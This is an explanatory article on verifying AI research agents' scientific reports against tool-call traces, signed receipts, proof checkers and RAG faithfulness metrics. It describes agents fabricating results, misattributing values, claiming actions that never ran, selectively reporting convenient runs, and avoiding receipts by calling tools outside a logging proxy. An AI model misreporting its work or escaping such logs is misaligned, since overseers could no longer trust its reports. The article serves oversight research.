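# Checking Agent-Written Scientific Claims Against Executed Tool Outputs

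## What is compared when a report is checked against tool outputs

An AI research agent is a language model that runs scientific software in a loop and then writes an account of what it did. In chemistry, the software may be a quantum-mechanics program, a database of crystal structures or a model that predicts molecular properties. The account is often laid out as a finished paper, and many readers never open the code or logs behind it. Because the language model generates the text word by word, nothing guarantees that a number in it equals the number a tool returned. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21 of 135 submissions in a public benchmark of agent-written papers passed an integrity audit. One response is to match each number or factual statement in an agent's report to a specific tool result.

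### From tool call to report

A tool call is one executed request to a program, together with its arguments and output. The chemistry agents tested in *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) follow the common pattern for making these calls. At each step, the model reasons about its task, requests one tool and receives the output, which is added to the text it reads at the next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of 10 to 100 calls, depending on the task.

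The model only requests a tool call, and the runtime (the software wrapped around the model) executes it and returns the output, as Basu (2026) explains in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. Checking depends on this separation because the runtime can keep a record that the model did not write. This record, called the trace, contains the calls and outputs in order, along with any saved result files.

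An agent's working folder can include files the agent wrote itself, and a number it typed into its notes is not evidence of an experimental result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore index only machine-written result files and leave out the paper's source text, the code and the notes. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes an agent system for financial trading, similarly excludes files that the model wrote or edited from tool evidence, even when their contents match a genuine output file.

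A trace also contains no links to the report. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that a log of calls shows which calls occurred but does not identify the scientific claim or tie it to a measurement. The check therefore has to link the claim to a measurement.

### Four steps, on an invented example

Take an invented case, small enough to verify by hand. An agent has to compare two candidate drug molecules, A and B. It calls a solubility predictor for each of them and a docking program for A. Docking estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, in kilocalories per mole, and a more negative value means tighter binding. The predictor works in log S, the base-ten logarithm of solubility in moles per litre, which is the usual scale in the field according to Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *DISSOLVR*.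 It also returns a standard deviation (sd) as an estimate of its error. The trace holds these outputs:

- solubility of A: log S −3.214, sd 0.41
- solubility of B: log S −4.108, sd 0.38
- docking of A: −8.43 kcal/mol

The agent then writes: "A (log S −3.21, sd 0.41) is about eight times as soluble as B (log S −4.11, sd 0.41) and docks at −8.43 kcal/mol."

The sentence contains six numbers. Extracting a claim from each means recording the number along with the compound, quantity and unit it refers to. The extraction rules affect the result because they determine which numbers are checked. Alfaqeeh and colleagues extract every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, and skip whole numbers because most of them are counts, indices or years. Under that rule, "eight times" would not be checked.

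To find candidate outputs for a reported number, the check lists every number in the trace with its label. The label is the path of keys leading to the value in a structured file, such as "solubility, B, sd", or the whole line in a log. Real runs can contain many thousands of entries, and the same digits appear under different labels.

Agents round numbers, so requiring identical digits would reject correct claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept a value match when |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ, where u is the tool's value, v is the reported value and d is the number of decimal places in the report. For percentages they also try 100u, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. A's log S passes because the tool's value of −3.214 and the reported −3.21 differ by 0.004, which is within the allowance of 0.005. A stricter check also compares labels, for instance by counting the words shared by the output's label and the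 text around the claim.

A checker usually needs more than two verdicts. The one in *Beyond fabrication* marks a claim as certified, unattributed (the digits occur but no source fits well enough) or untraced (no usable result contains the digits). Basu sorts claims by the kind of evidence they need. A statement that quotes a tool directly needs a matching output, and an inference needs its premises in the trace. A statement that a search found nothing, such as "no commercial supplier was found", needs an empty result, so looking for a matching number would be the wrong test. Such statements are common in chemistry reports.

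Yin and colleagues set out the same sequence as linked records for a false claim of a 4.2-point accuracy gain. One record holds the experiment log, another holds the extracted claim and a pointer to the exact row and value it relies on, and the last holds the verdict, with the claimed and recorded values side by side. They describe a design and do not report a measured error rate for it.

### Presence and provenance

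The simplest check tests only whether a reported number appears anywhere in the trace. A provenance check also requires the number to come from the specific result that the sentence describes.

| Number in the sentence | What the trace holds | Class | Presence check | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.21, log S of A | −3.214 | rounded | match | match |
| 0.41, sd of A | 0.41 | copied | match | match |
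| "eight times" | no such value | derived | no match | needs a calculation |
| −4.11, log S of B | −4.108 | rounded | match | match |
| 0.41, sd of B | 0.38 for B; 0.41 belongs to A | misattributed | match | mismatch |
| −8.43, docking of A | −8.43 | copied | match | match |

The presence check gets two rows wrong. It passes 0.41, the only wrong number in the sentence, because 0.41 appears in the trace. It also finds no match for the ratio, which is correct because the two log values differ by 0.894, and 10 to the power 0.894 is 7.8, or about eight. A careless implementation that reads "eight" as 8 and ignores minus signs does worse. It passes the ratio by matching it to the docking energy, which rounds to 8 without its sign but is unrelated to solubility.

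A matching number in the agent's files supports a claim only if both refer to the same quantity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe two papers that illustrate this. One reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the agent's files contain 0.87487 under a key that names that entropy. The other reports 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the entry that best fits the sentence is a training setting, and human annotators labelled the claim as coming from the wrong source.

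An even plainer example comes from finance, where claims are checked against company filings instead of tool outputs. Asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, the model GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing lists 256 shares for one member firm, but the group held 2,854,645. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) gives each claim separate verdicts on value, binding and support so that such errors stay visible. The value verdict covers whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding verdict covers whether the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope named in the claim. The support verdict covers whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both the value and the binding. The answer of 256 passes on value but fails on binding and support. So does "$0.54 million" for a figure that the filing prints as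 $542, because the value check deliberately leaves scale to the binding verdict.

Provenance also depends partly on which run produced a value. An agent may run the same solubility predictor three times with different settings and get three log S values for the same compound. In *Vibe-Trading*, a matching value from another run cannot support a claim about the selected run.

Derived numbers need a different kind of evidence. *Vibe-Trading* requires an expression that yields the reported result and admitted evidence for each of its inputs. For "eight times", that means the two log S values and the rule for turning their difference into a ratio. Some systems record whether a number is derived when they store it. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook for people and agents that marks each value as either "Reader", meaning that software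 read it from a data file, or "Derived". Its users stored 45 Reader values and only one Derived value, so the notebook has had little use with derived numbers.

### Groundedness and truth

A claim is grounded when the trace supports it, but comparing the claim with the trace cannot determine whether it is true. If the agent corrects B's sd to 0.38, the trace supports every number in the sentence, yet B may still turn out to dissolve better than A.

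The predictor could be handling molecules unlike the measured ones it learned from. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), which describes a chemistry software library, warns that predictions are trustworthy only for molecules that resemble the training data. Ramani and colleagues' model had a root-mean-square error of 0.63 log units on a collection that tested it on rarely studied solvents, and 0.88 on a separate dataset containing only dissolved compounds new to the model. Some of that error comes from the measurements, since laboratories disagree with one another by an estimated 0.6 to 0.8 log units. But 0.88 log units is a factor of about 7.6, nearly the whole advantage that the agent claims for A.

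The reported sd is a weak safeguard. Even if the two standard deviations are accurate and the errors are independent, the "eight times" figure has a range of about two to about twenty-eight. The standard deviations may also be too small, in which case an agent that copies "0.41" correctly still understates the error. *When Active Learning Fails* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty estimates on materials and molecules unlike the training data, and found that adjustments that made the estimates well calibrated on familiar data could make them worse on unfamiliar data.

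An agent can also run the wrong calculation successfully. Liu and colleagues describe a quantum-chemistry calculation with the wrong spin multiplicity, the setting that fixes how many electrons are unpaired. Such a calculation can finish normally and return a plausible energy. Their agents often submitted chemically invalid results although the tools had run without error. An agent can also choose the wrong tool. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) observes that many chemistry tools look alike but differ in their assumptions or in what they predict. If the agent uses a predictor of some other property and copies its output faithfully, the result passes a presence check. A provenance check detects the error only if the trace labels the output with the property predicted.

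Some of these problems have their own checks. *Scikit-fingerprints* offers eleven methods for judging whether a new molecule falls inside the range of the training data, and when an agent runs one, the trace records the result, so a report can be checked against it. The graders in *Crucible* also compare many answers with published references, for example to within 1.0 kcal/mol for a reaction energy. This works on a benchmark, where the answers are already published, but a new molecule has no published answer, so groundedness may be all that a reader can test.

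### How to read an accuracy figure

To measure how well a check works, someone has to decide which claims the trace supports. Usually two people label the same claims, and Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. If two annotators label 20 claims, each calls 16 supported, and they agree on 18, then pₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. The annotators in *Beyond fabrication* agreed on 93.8% of 48 claims, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa was 0.75 before one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules.

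With labels in hand, the rest is counting. Here is an invented result for a check on 100 claims.

| Human label | Certified | Rejected | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 24 | 2 | 54 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 1 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 65 | 100 |

Precision is the share of certified claims that are supported, here 24 of 25, or 96%. Recall is the share of supported claims that the check certifies, here 24 of 80, or 30%. Coverage is the share of all claims that the check certifies, here 25%. A false alarm is a supported claim that the check rejects. There are two, which is 2.5% of the 80 supported claims but 20% of the 10 rejections, so a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given.

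Precision and recall have different meanings for the same check when a study aims to catch errors rather than certify claims. Precision is then the share of rejections that are real errors (8 of 10), and recall is the share of errors caught (8 of 20).

High precision with low coverage is easy to produce, and often deliberate. A check that certifies a number only when the digits match and the labels clearly agree will seldom certify a wrong one, but it gives no verdict on the rest, which can be a large share. The invented sentence packs six numbers together, so the words around B's log S include A's name, an sd and a docking energy, which dilute the overlap with the correct label. The ratio can't be certified either, because it has no entry to match.

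Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this trade-off on real papers. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims that the checker certified, a precision of 92%, but it certified only an estimated 23% of all claims. The annotators could also trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. Treating uncertified claims as false would therefore be wrong more often than right, and the researchers send these claims to human review.

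Low coverage also makes comparisons between agents unreliable. The automatic scorer in *NumTrace* left 36.8% of the claims written by Claude Opus 5.5 unscored, against 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, mostly because the cited source contained no figure the scorer could use as a reference. Zhu and colleagues therefore report coverage alongside accuracy and decline to rank the agents. Judged against an expert's review, the scorer also wrongly fails claims about binding at a rate of about 20% and wrongly passes them at a rate of about 5%.

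## What signed records and formal proofs guarantee

Some properties of a check follow from its design alone. If the runtime writes a record that the model cannot alter, a claim about a tool call that never ran will have no matching entry. How useful this guarantee is depends on what the record contains, who keeps it and which part of the claim it covers.

### The record a check needs

A usable record contains at least the arguments of each call, the raw output, the time and the identity of the run. Without the arguments, a reader can't tell which compound has a solubility of −4.108. The time gives the order of the calls, and the run identity distinguishes repeated runs of the same predictor.

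Outsiders can rarely see such a record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 runnable research systems and found that 20 (83%) release their code, but only nine (38%) release random seeds or execution traces. The 38% overstates how many release a record of a run, because it counts seeds, which only fix a program's random choices and help someone repeat the run. One of the nine, ResearchAgent, released seeds but no traces. The survey also includes five systems from materials science, chemistry and similar laboratory work, of which only ChemCrow released traces.

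One person did the coding from the full papers. A second coder, who worked from abstracts, agreed on released artifacts for nine of ten sampled systems. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs. Developers may also keep unpublished traces that let them, but not their readers, check their reports.

### A NabaOS receipt, field by field

Basu's system, NabaOS, issues a signed receipt for every tool call. He designed it for personal assistants that search email or fetch web pages, but the format would suit a chemistry tool equally well. This is what a receipt might hold for the invented solubility prediction on molecule B:

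| Field | Content | Covered by the printed signature formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a unique code for this call | yes |
| Tool name | solubility predictor | yes |
| Input hash | hash of the arguments | yes |
| Output hash | hash of the raw output | yes |
| Result count | 1 | no |
| Facts | compound B, log S −4.108, sd 0.38 | no |
| Timestamp | when the call ran | yes |
| Duration | how long it took | no |

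A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. NabaOS uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code. The same data always gives the same code, but changing one digit of the log S gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second output with the same code. The runtime writes the arguments in a standard layout before hashing them, so that identical arguments give identical hashes.

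A reader cannot recover the output from its hash. They can use the receipt to confirm that a saved copy of the output is the original, but only if someone saved a copy. The receipt's facts field partly makes up for this. For each tool, a small piece of code selects the values to record as facts, and the check compares the agent's claims with those values. If that code leaves out the standard deviation, the receipt has no value to compare with a reported standard deviation.

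A plain hash doesn't prevent tampering, because anyone who changes the output can compute a new hash for it. The signature therefore uses HMAC, a standard method of mixing a secret key into the hash:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, m is the message, K is the key padded to a fixed length, and opad and ipad are published constants. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Nobody can compute the right value for an altered message without K. The runtime holds the key and the model has no access to it, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.

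The signature covers less than Basu claims. His text lists the result count among the fields that nobody can change without invalidating the signature, but the formula he prints covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the timestamp. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5, or B's sd from 0.38 to 0.41, and the signature would still be valid.

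Despite this gap, the check still catches a model that only misreports a count, because it compares the model's number with a stored one that the model cannot edit. The gap matters when an auditor receives the receipts later and has to trust the facts in them. Signing the two missing fields would close it, as would recomputing them from a saved copy of the raw output, whose hash is covered by the signature. An implementation may also sign more fields than the paper shows.

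### How NabaOS checks four kinds of claim

After a call, the runtime gives the model the raw output and the receipt's identifier. The model writes its answer, and it labels each claim with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on. A separate program then tests the labels. Four invented sentences show what it does:

- "The predicted log S of B is −4.11." The model labels this as direct tool output. The program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the value with the stored facts, for which it needs some allowance for rounding.
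- "A is about eight times as soluble as B." This is an inference, so the program confirms that its premises, the two log S values, are among the stored facts. It does not repeat the calculation, and "eighty times" would pass on the same premises. Catching that error takes a declared formula that a program can recompute.
- "The search returned no commercial supplier for B." For this claim of absence, the receipt for the supplier search must have a result count of zero.
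- "B is unlikely to be toxic." If the agent ran no toxicity tool and cites no source, the program marks the claim as ungrounded.

The model being checked supplies the labels. In Basu's experiments, about 92% of Claude's responses included them, against 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for models with openly available weights. NabaOS treats an unlabelled response as wholly ungrounded. A model could also label an inference as direct output, and the program can then only roughly compare the claim with the stored facts. Invented receipts, wrong counts and false claims of absence are easier to detect because the program doesn't need labels to find them. Basu's detection rates, which run from 78% to 94% for different planted errors, measure the whole procedure, including the steps that rely on labels and rough comparison.

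### Signing outside the agent's process

HMAC uses the same key to create and verify signatures, so any journal or outside reviewer able to verify a NabaOS receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) instead uses Ed25519 signatures, which are created with a private key and verified with a public key that anyone may hold.

Epistemic Guard also moves the signing out of the agent's own process, where a malicious plug-in could read the key from memory. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for requests and replies. Epistemic Guard places a proxy, which is a separate program, between the agent and each tool server. The proxy forwards the messages, signs a receipt for each call and adds it to a log. Each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later deletion or reordering breaks the chain of hashes.

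The proxy distinguishes four outcomes of a call:

- the tool ran and finished normally
- the tool ran and returned an error
- the server rejected the request before running anything, for instance because an argument was invalid
- the server crashed partway through

Only a call that finished normally can support a claim such as "I saved the optimised geometry". The distinction also matters when an agent claims that something is absent, because a failed database query and a query with no hits can both leave it with nothing to report. Maxwell ran ten live calls of each of the four types, and the proxy classified all 40 correctly.

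The log is complete only if the agent can't run tools outside the proxy. An agent that starts a quantum-chemistry program from an unproxied command line leaves no receipt. If the private key is stored in a file, the proxy also needs its own user account or container, because otherwise local code running under the agent's account could read the key.

Matching sentences to receipts is much less certain than signing the receipts. A small language model first looks for claims that the agent completed an action. Fixed rules then compare the claimed action, count and target with the signed arguments. On 60 live traces, this caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies. Six of those false alarms came from unfamiliar tool names and seven from correct reports of failed attempts. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each leads to one retry, whereas a missed fabrication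 can corrupt later work.

There is a larger gap for scientific reports. A reply needs a receipt only if it claims a completed action, and the rules compare sentences with a tool call's arguments, not its returned values. A reply stating "The log S of B is −3.21" would probably pass unchecked.

### Tying the sentence to the run

A report can cite a real source and include a real trace that don't belong together, for example if someone attaches a sentence from one run to the log of another. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a single hash over the exact sentence and its position in the answer, the exact passage it relies on, the ordered events up to that answer, and the version of the source that the agent was allowed to read. Swapping any of these changes the hash.

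They tested this with 1,280 deliberate swaps and detected 1,275. When sentences were moved between answers, a citation plus an independent trace caught 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised that only to 23%, while the joint hash caught 99%.

This design has no signing key. It relies on a trusted program to record the events, and it detects later changes to that record. A person who could rewrite the entire saved package could also recompute its hashes, and the change would then be detectable only if someone had kept the originals elsewhere. Hu and colleagues rely on other means, such as a signed log, to prove where the observations came from.

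They also report separate verdicts on each claim's integrity (whether the pieces are intact and belong together) and support (whether the passage backs the sentence). To show why one verdict can't replace the other, they altered each of 16 valid receipts in ten ways. Nine alterations were structural, such as a changed quotation or reordered events, and the integrity check rejected all 144 resulting receipts. The tenth kept the structure but substituted a false claim that shared many words with the passage, and a simple word-overlap test of support accepted all 16.

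That test accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words, ignoring single characters, occur in the passage. Suppose the agent writes "solubility of compound B: log S −3.214" and cites the output "solubility of compound B: log S −4.108". The number doesn't match, but the claim's other four countable words (solubility, of, compound, log) do, so the overlap is 80% and the claim passes even though it gives compound A's value for compound B.

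A stricter test requires every number and named entity in the claim to occur in the passage, and also checks for contradictions. On 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages, it accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for word overlap. It would reject the false log S above, but also the correct "eight times". The error rates may not carry over to numerical logs, because the passages were text.

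### Letting a proof checker issue the verdict

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a more demanding approach that uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean's core, called the kernel, mechanically checks every step of a proof. In EG-VAR, only the kernel, not the language model, can mark a claim "Verified".

Suppose the two solubility predictions are in a table and the question is which molecule has the higher log S. The system works through it like this:

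1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal with a blank for the answer. The goal asks for a molecule together with a proof that its log S is the highest in the table.
2. The model requests a lookup. The runtime carries it out and returns the result with an attestation, a formal token that only the runtime can create.
3. A rule called a lift connects the stored data to a fact about the world. The token records that a certain cell contains −3.214, and the lift turns this into "the predicted log S of A is −3.214". Lifts are prepared in advance for each source and audited before use.
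4. The model fills in the blank with "A" and proposes a proof, which the kernel accepts or rejects.

If the kernel rejects the proof, the model reads the error message and tries again. If no proof is accepted within a fixed number of steps, the system abstains, publishing no answer but keeping a log of what it tried. The claim may still be true, since the model may have failed to find a proof, or the source may have no lift for that kind of fact.

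Ren proves two theorems about this arrangement. The first, about evidence, applies when a run ends in "Verified" and the proof file uses only permitted assumptions. Every observation in the proof then comes from a tool call that the runtime recorded, and every other assumption comes from Lean itself, EG-VAR's fixed definitions or the audited lifts. The second, about reasoning, guarantees that every accepted step follows from those assumptions by Lean's rules.

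Both theorems assume that the kernel, the fixed definitions, the lifts and the Python runtime are correct. They don't assume that the language models are reliable, because a bad model can waste steps but can't create an attestation. The first theorem also has a condition on permitted assumptions. A separate script rechecks the list of these assumptions, but it doesn't run when EG-VAR produces an answer. An auditor who wants to confirm the condition has to run the script afterwards, but doesn't need to run the language model again.

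Neither theorem covers the translation in step 1. If the model formalises the question as "which molecule has the lowest log S", the kernel can verify a correct answer to the wrong question. *EG-VAR*, a companion abstract, lists such translation mistakes as one of three ways an output can be verified and still wrong. Errors in a lift can also pass verification. If a curator reads log S as the logarithm of grams per litre, every proof built on that lift repeats the mistake, and the kernel still accepts it.

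Ren's tests indicate how often translation fails. With formal goals prepared in advance, EG-VAR answered all 120 selected table questions correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no proof checker answered 114 correctly. When a language model had to write the goals, the share of correct answers fell to 84.2% with Claude Sonnet and 87.5% with Claude Opus. Translation errors affected four of the 120 questions with Sonnet (3.3%) and two with Opus (1.7%). Most of the other failures were due to ambiguous questions, abstentions and, with Sonnet, runs in which the model gave up.

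Another of Ren's tests is closer to a chemist's worry that an agent will report a value it remembers instead of the one it has just computed. The test used tables altered to contradict common knowledge. With tools but no proof checker, Sonnet followed the table on 16 of 20 questions when the changes were large and on 18 of 20 when they were small. EG-VAR followed the table every time, but so did the smaller Claude Haiku with tools alone, so it is hard to say how much the proof checker adds in general.

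All of these questions concerned single tables. A chemistry log would first need its own lifts, including one that relates a difference in log S to a ratio of solubilities, for claims such as "eight times". *From Prompts to Proof Obligations* proposes attaching to ordinary prose a formal statement of what the sentence claims, which sources it may use and when the system must abstain. That would at least let a reader inspect how the prose was translated into formal terms.

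### Where a valid receipt is not enough

A valid receipt is strong evidence that the runtime made a call and that the tool returned a particular output. A report can still be wrong even if every receipt is valid.

The agent may misread the output. In the invented report, it gave B's standard deviation as 0.41, which is A's. NabaOS's check catches this error if the model cites B's receipt, which stores the value 0.38. If the model cites A's receipt, the number matches, and the check catches the error only if it also compares the compound names. Basu acknowledges that checking receipts may not catch a misleading paraphrase of a tool's output.

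The agent may also have made the wrong tool call. A quantum-chemistry run with the wrong spin multiplicity returns a real energy, and the runtime signs it like any other. A receipt helps a reviewer catch this error only if it stores the arguments in readable form. Epistemic Guard does this, but NabaOS stores only a hash of the arguments, so a reviewer would have to guess the full set and check whether the hash matches. A tool server can also return false data, and Maxwell points out that the receipt is then false even though its signature is valid.

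Receipts do help expose selective reporting. NabaOS issues a receipt for every tool call in a session, so it can list the receipts that no sentence in the report cites. If an agent ran the predictor three times and reported only the most convenient value, the other two runs would be on that list. The list wouldn't show whether the agent had a good reason to drop them, and it wouldn't include runs from an earlier session.

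### Claim-aware traces as a proposal

Yin and colleagues propose that research agents record claims, evidence and verdicts, and the links between them, as they work. Each verdict is recorded with the checker's version. Every claim in the final report must have linked evidence, a failed check or an "unsupported" label. If a later checker disagrees with a verdict, the log keeps both verdicts. Signatures and hash chains are optional for high-stakes uses.

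Their laboratory example shows what this could add to a receipt. An automated laboratory makes a sample, measures its X-ray diffraction pattern and announces a new material, and other scientists dispute the claim. In a real case, A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for inorganic materials, reported dozens of new compounds in 2023, and outside researchers questioned how it had identified them. In the proposed log, the novelty claim would link to the instrument file, the set of known materials used for comparison and the rule for calling something new. A reviewer could then see whether the dispute was about the measurement, how software interpreted it, the comparison or the rule.

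Yin and colleagues have not evaluated the proposal. They suggest testing whether independent auditors can recover the evidence for each claim, and whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with the proposed log than with the best existing records. They also leave open how finely to divide the record, which they consider the hardest question. A single geometry optimisation can produce hundreds of intermediate energies, and each field would have to decide which ones to record.

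## Methods borrowed from retrieval-augmented generation, and their measured accuracy

A signed log can establish what a tool returned, but a check still has to match the report's sentences to the log, and many sentences contain no number to look up. Research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) already has methods for this matching. In RAG, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question, and a language model then writes an answer based on them.

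Language models can still make errors when they have the source at hand. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard that tests how well models summarise supplied documents. In its October 2026 edition, the latest models of four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Developers of RAG systems therefore need to know whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The same question applies to an agent's report, with tool outputs in place of passages.

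### Atomic claims and the faithfulness score

The standard procedure splits an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It pairs each claim with passages and tests for entailment, meaning that the passages, if true, make the claim true. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, define the faithfulness of an answer as

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of claims in the answer and |V| is the number that the passages support.

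Here are two invented sentences from an agent's report on molecules A and B: "The geometry optimisation of A converged, with water as the solvent. The toxicity database lists B as non-mutagenic, so B is safe to handle." The procedure would treat them like this:

| Atomic claim | Tool output paired with it | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The optimisation of A converged. | A, optimisation: converged | yes |
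| The optimisation of A used water as the solvent. | A, solvent model: water | yes |
| The toxicity database lists B as non-mutagenic. | B, mutagenicity: negative | yes |
| B is safe to handle. | B, mutagenicity: negative | no |

The last claim fails because a substance that causes no mutations can still be corrosive or poisonous. Three of the four claims pass, so F is 0.75.

The one unsupported claim could get somebody hurt, but F gives it the same weight as the claim about the choice of solvent. If the agent added six correct statements about its settings, F would rise to 0.9 and the dangerous claim would still be there. *GSAR* (2026) similarly objects that existing scores give a claim backed by a tool-verified value the same weight as one backed by general domain knowledge. The separate verdicts are more useful than the ratio to someone checking a report.

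DeepEval, a software package for evaluating language models, defines "faithfulness" differently, counting a claim as faithful unless the retrieved passages contradict it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that answers written from retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without passages scored 0.978. Almost every claim in the second group passed because there were no passages to contradict it. An agent that never ran a tool could get a nearly perfect score for the same reason.

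### Scores that split the answer first

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured the factual accuracy of biographies written by language models. They asked three systems to write about 183 people. A language model split each biography into atomic claims, annotators corrected the splits, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them.

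Human fact-checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. For each fact, it retrieves Wikipedia passages, gives them to a language model with the fact and the question "True or False?", and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. For each system tested, the best version of the estimator came within two percentage points of the human score.

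That accuracy applies to the average, which can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose 20 of a text's 100 facts are unsupported. An estimator that accepts ten of those 20 and rejects ten supported facts correctly reports that 80% are supported, but it misses half the errors. Min and colleagues found a milder case. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller Llama model did, but for two of the three systems, an estimator built on the Llama model came closer to the true average because its errors in the two directions tended to cancel out. An auditor deciding which sentence to correct needs accurate individual verdicts.

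FActScore also assumes that the source does not contradict itself. This is roughly true of Wikipedia for biographies, but often not of a trace, because repeated runs can leave conflicting values for the same compound.

RAGAS, by Es and colleagues, prompts a language model twice, first to split the answer into statements and then to judge each statement against the retrieved passages, with a short explanation and a yes or no. It has no numerical threshold to set. Es and colleagues tested it on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, where it had to pick the more faithful of two answers. It agreed with human annotators 95% of the time, compared with 72% for asking ChatGPT to score each answer from 0 to 10. However, ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page, so the result is little evidence of how well RAGAS would find one wrong statement in an otherwise careful report.

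Both scores date from 2023, and newer tools have built on them. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. *SIRIN* (2026) describes a toolkit that combines LLM judges with two methods for examining the model itself rather than comparing texts. One trains a classifier on the model's internal activations, and the other combines 38 measures of the model's confidence during generation. These signals may show that a sentence is doubtful, but they can't identify the tool call that a provenance check needs.

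### Trained entailment checkers

A trained checker is a fairly small model that takes a piece of evidence and a claim and returns a score. Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AlignScore*, built one with 355 million parameters. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains how it handles long texts. It cuts the evidence into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answer into sentences, then scores every sentence against every chunk:

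score = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ p(i, j)

Here n is the number of sentences and p(i, j) is the probability that chunk j supports sentence i. Each sentence keeps the score of its best chunk, and the final score is the average over sentences. If three sentences have best scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the average is 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer passes even though one sentence has almost no support. Checking a report would require applying the threshold to each sentence separately.

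The checker in *MiniCheck* (2024) scores one sentence against one document and accepts the sentence if the score is above 0.5. If there are several documents, support from any one of them is enough. The largest version has 770 million parameters. Its training data are designed to make it combine information from different places. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a fact only when taken together, and then a document containing all of the pairs. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gave a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. A second method deleted sentences from real documents. The two methods yielded about 14,000 examples, and the training data also include 21,000 from an existing entailment collection.

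Studies of such checkers usually report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

On a test of about 13,000 claims, MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. A checker that accepts every claim would score 50%, however rare the errors are. MiniCheck cost $0.24 to run and GPT-4 cost $107. AlignScore cost $0.20 and scored 70.4%, 4.9 points below GPT-4, although Zha and colleagues had reported that it matched or beat earlier metrics based on GPT-4.

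*MiniCheck* also tested whether checkers do better when they split sentences into atomic claims first. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Checking whole sentences was good enough on these documents. Splitting is still useful in a report because it shows which part of a sentence failed.

Larger fine-tuned checkers followed, and in 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability and generate no text. Hobbs and Hinson report that these models hold the top five places on the public leaderboard for this test. Other researchers still use compact models that generate text. The *ThinknCheck* (2026) model writes a short chain of reasoning that a reviewer can examine, then answers yes or no.

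### LLM judges

A large general-purpose model can do the same job with only a prompt. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses several such models as judges to evaluate long answers based on a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes two phases. The judges first disqualify responses that don't fulfil the user's request, so a safe but useless answer earns no credit. They then decide whether the document fully supports the response.

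The judges receive the request, the response and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and return a verdict on the whole response, which fails if it contains a single unsupported statement. An agent's report with 59 supported claims and one unsupported claim would score 0.98 for faithfulness under RAGAS, but these judges would fail it.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 1,719 examples and that its first judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the initial results with 83.6%, which is a score for the responses it wrote, not a measure of the judges' accuracy. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same prompts but uses newer judges. The prompts deliberately avoid expert knowledge and mathematical reasoning, and a chemistry report contains a lot of both.

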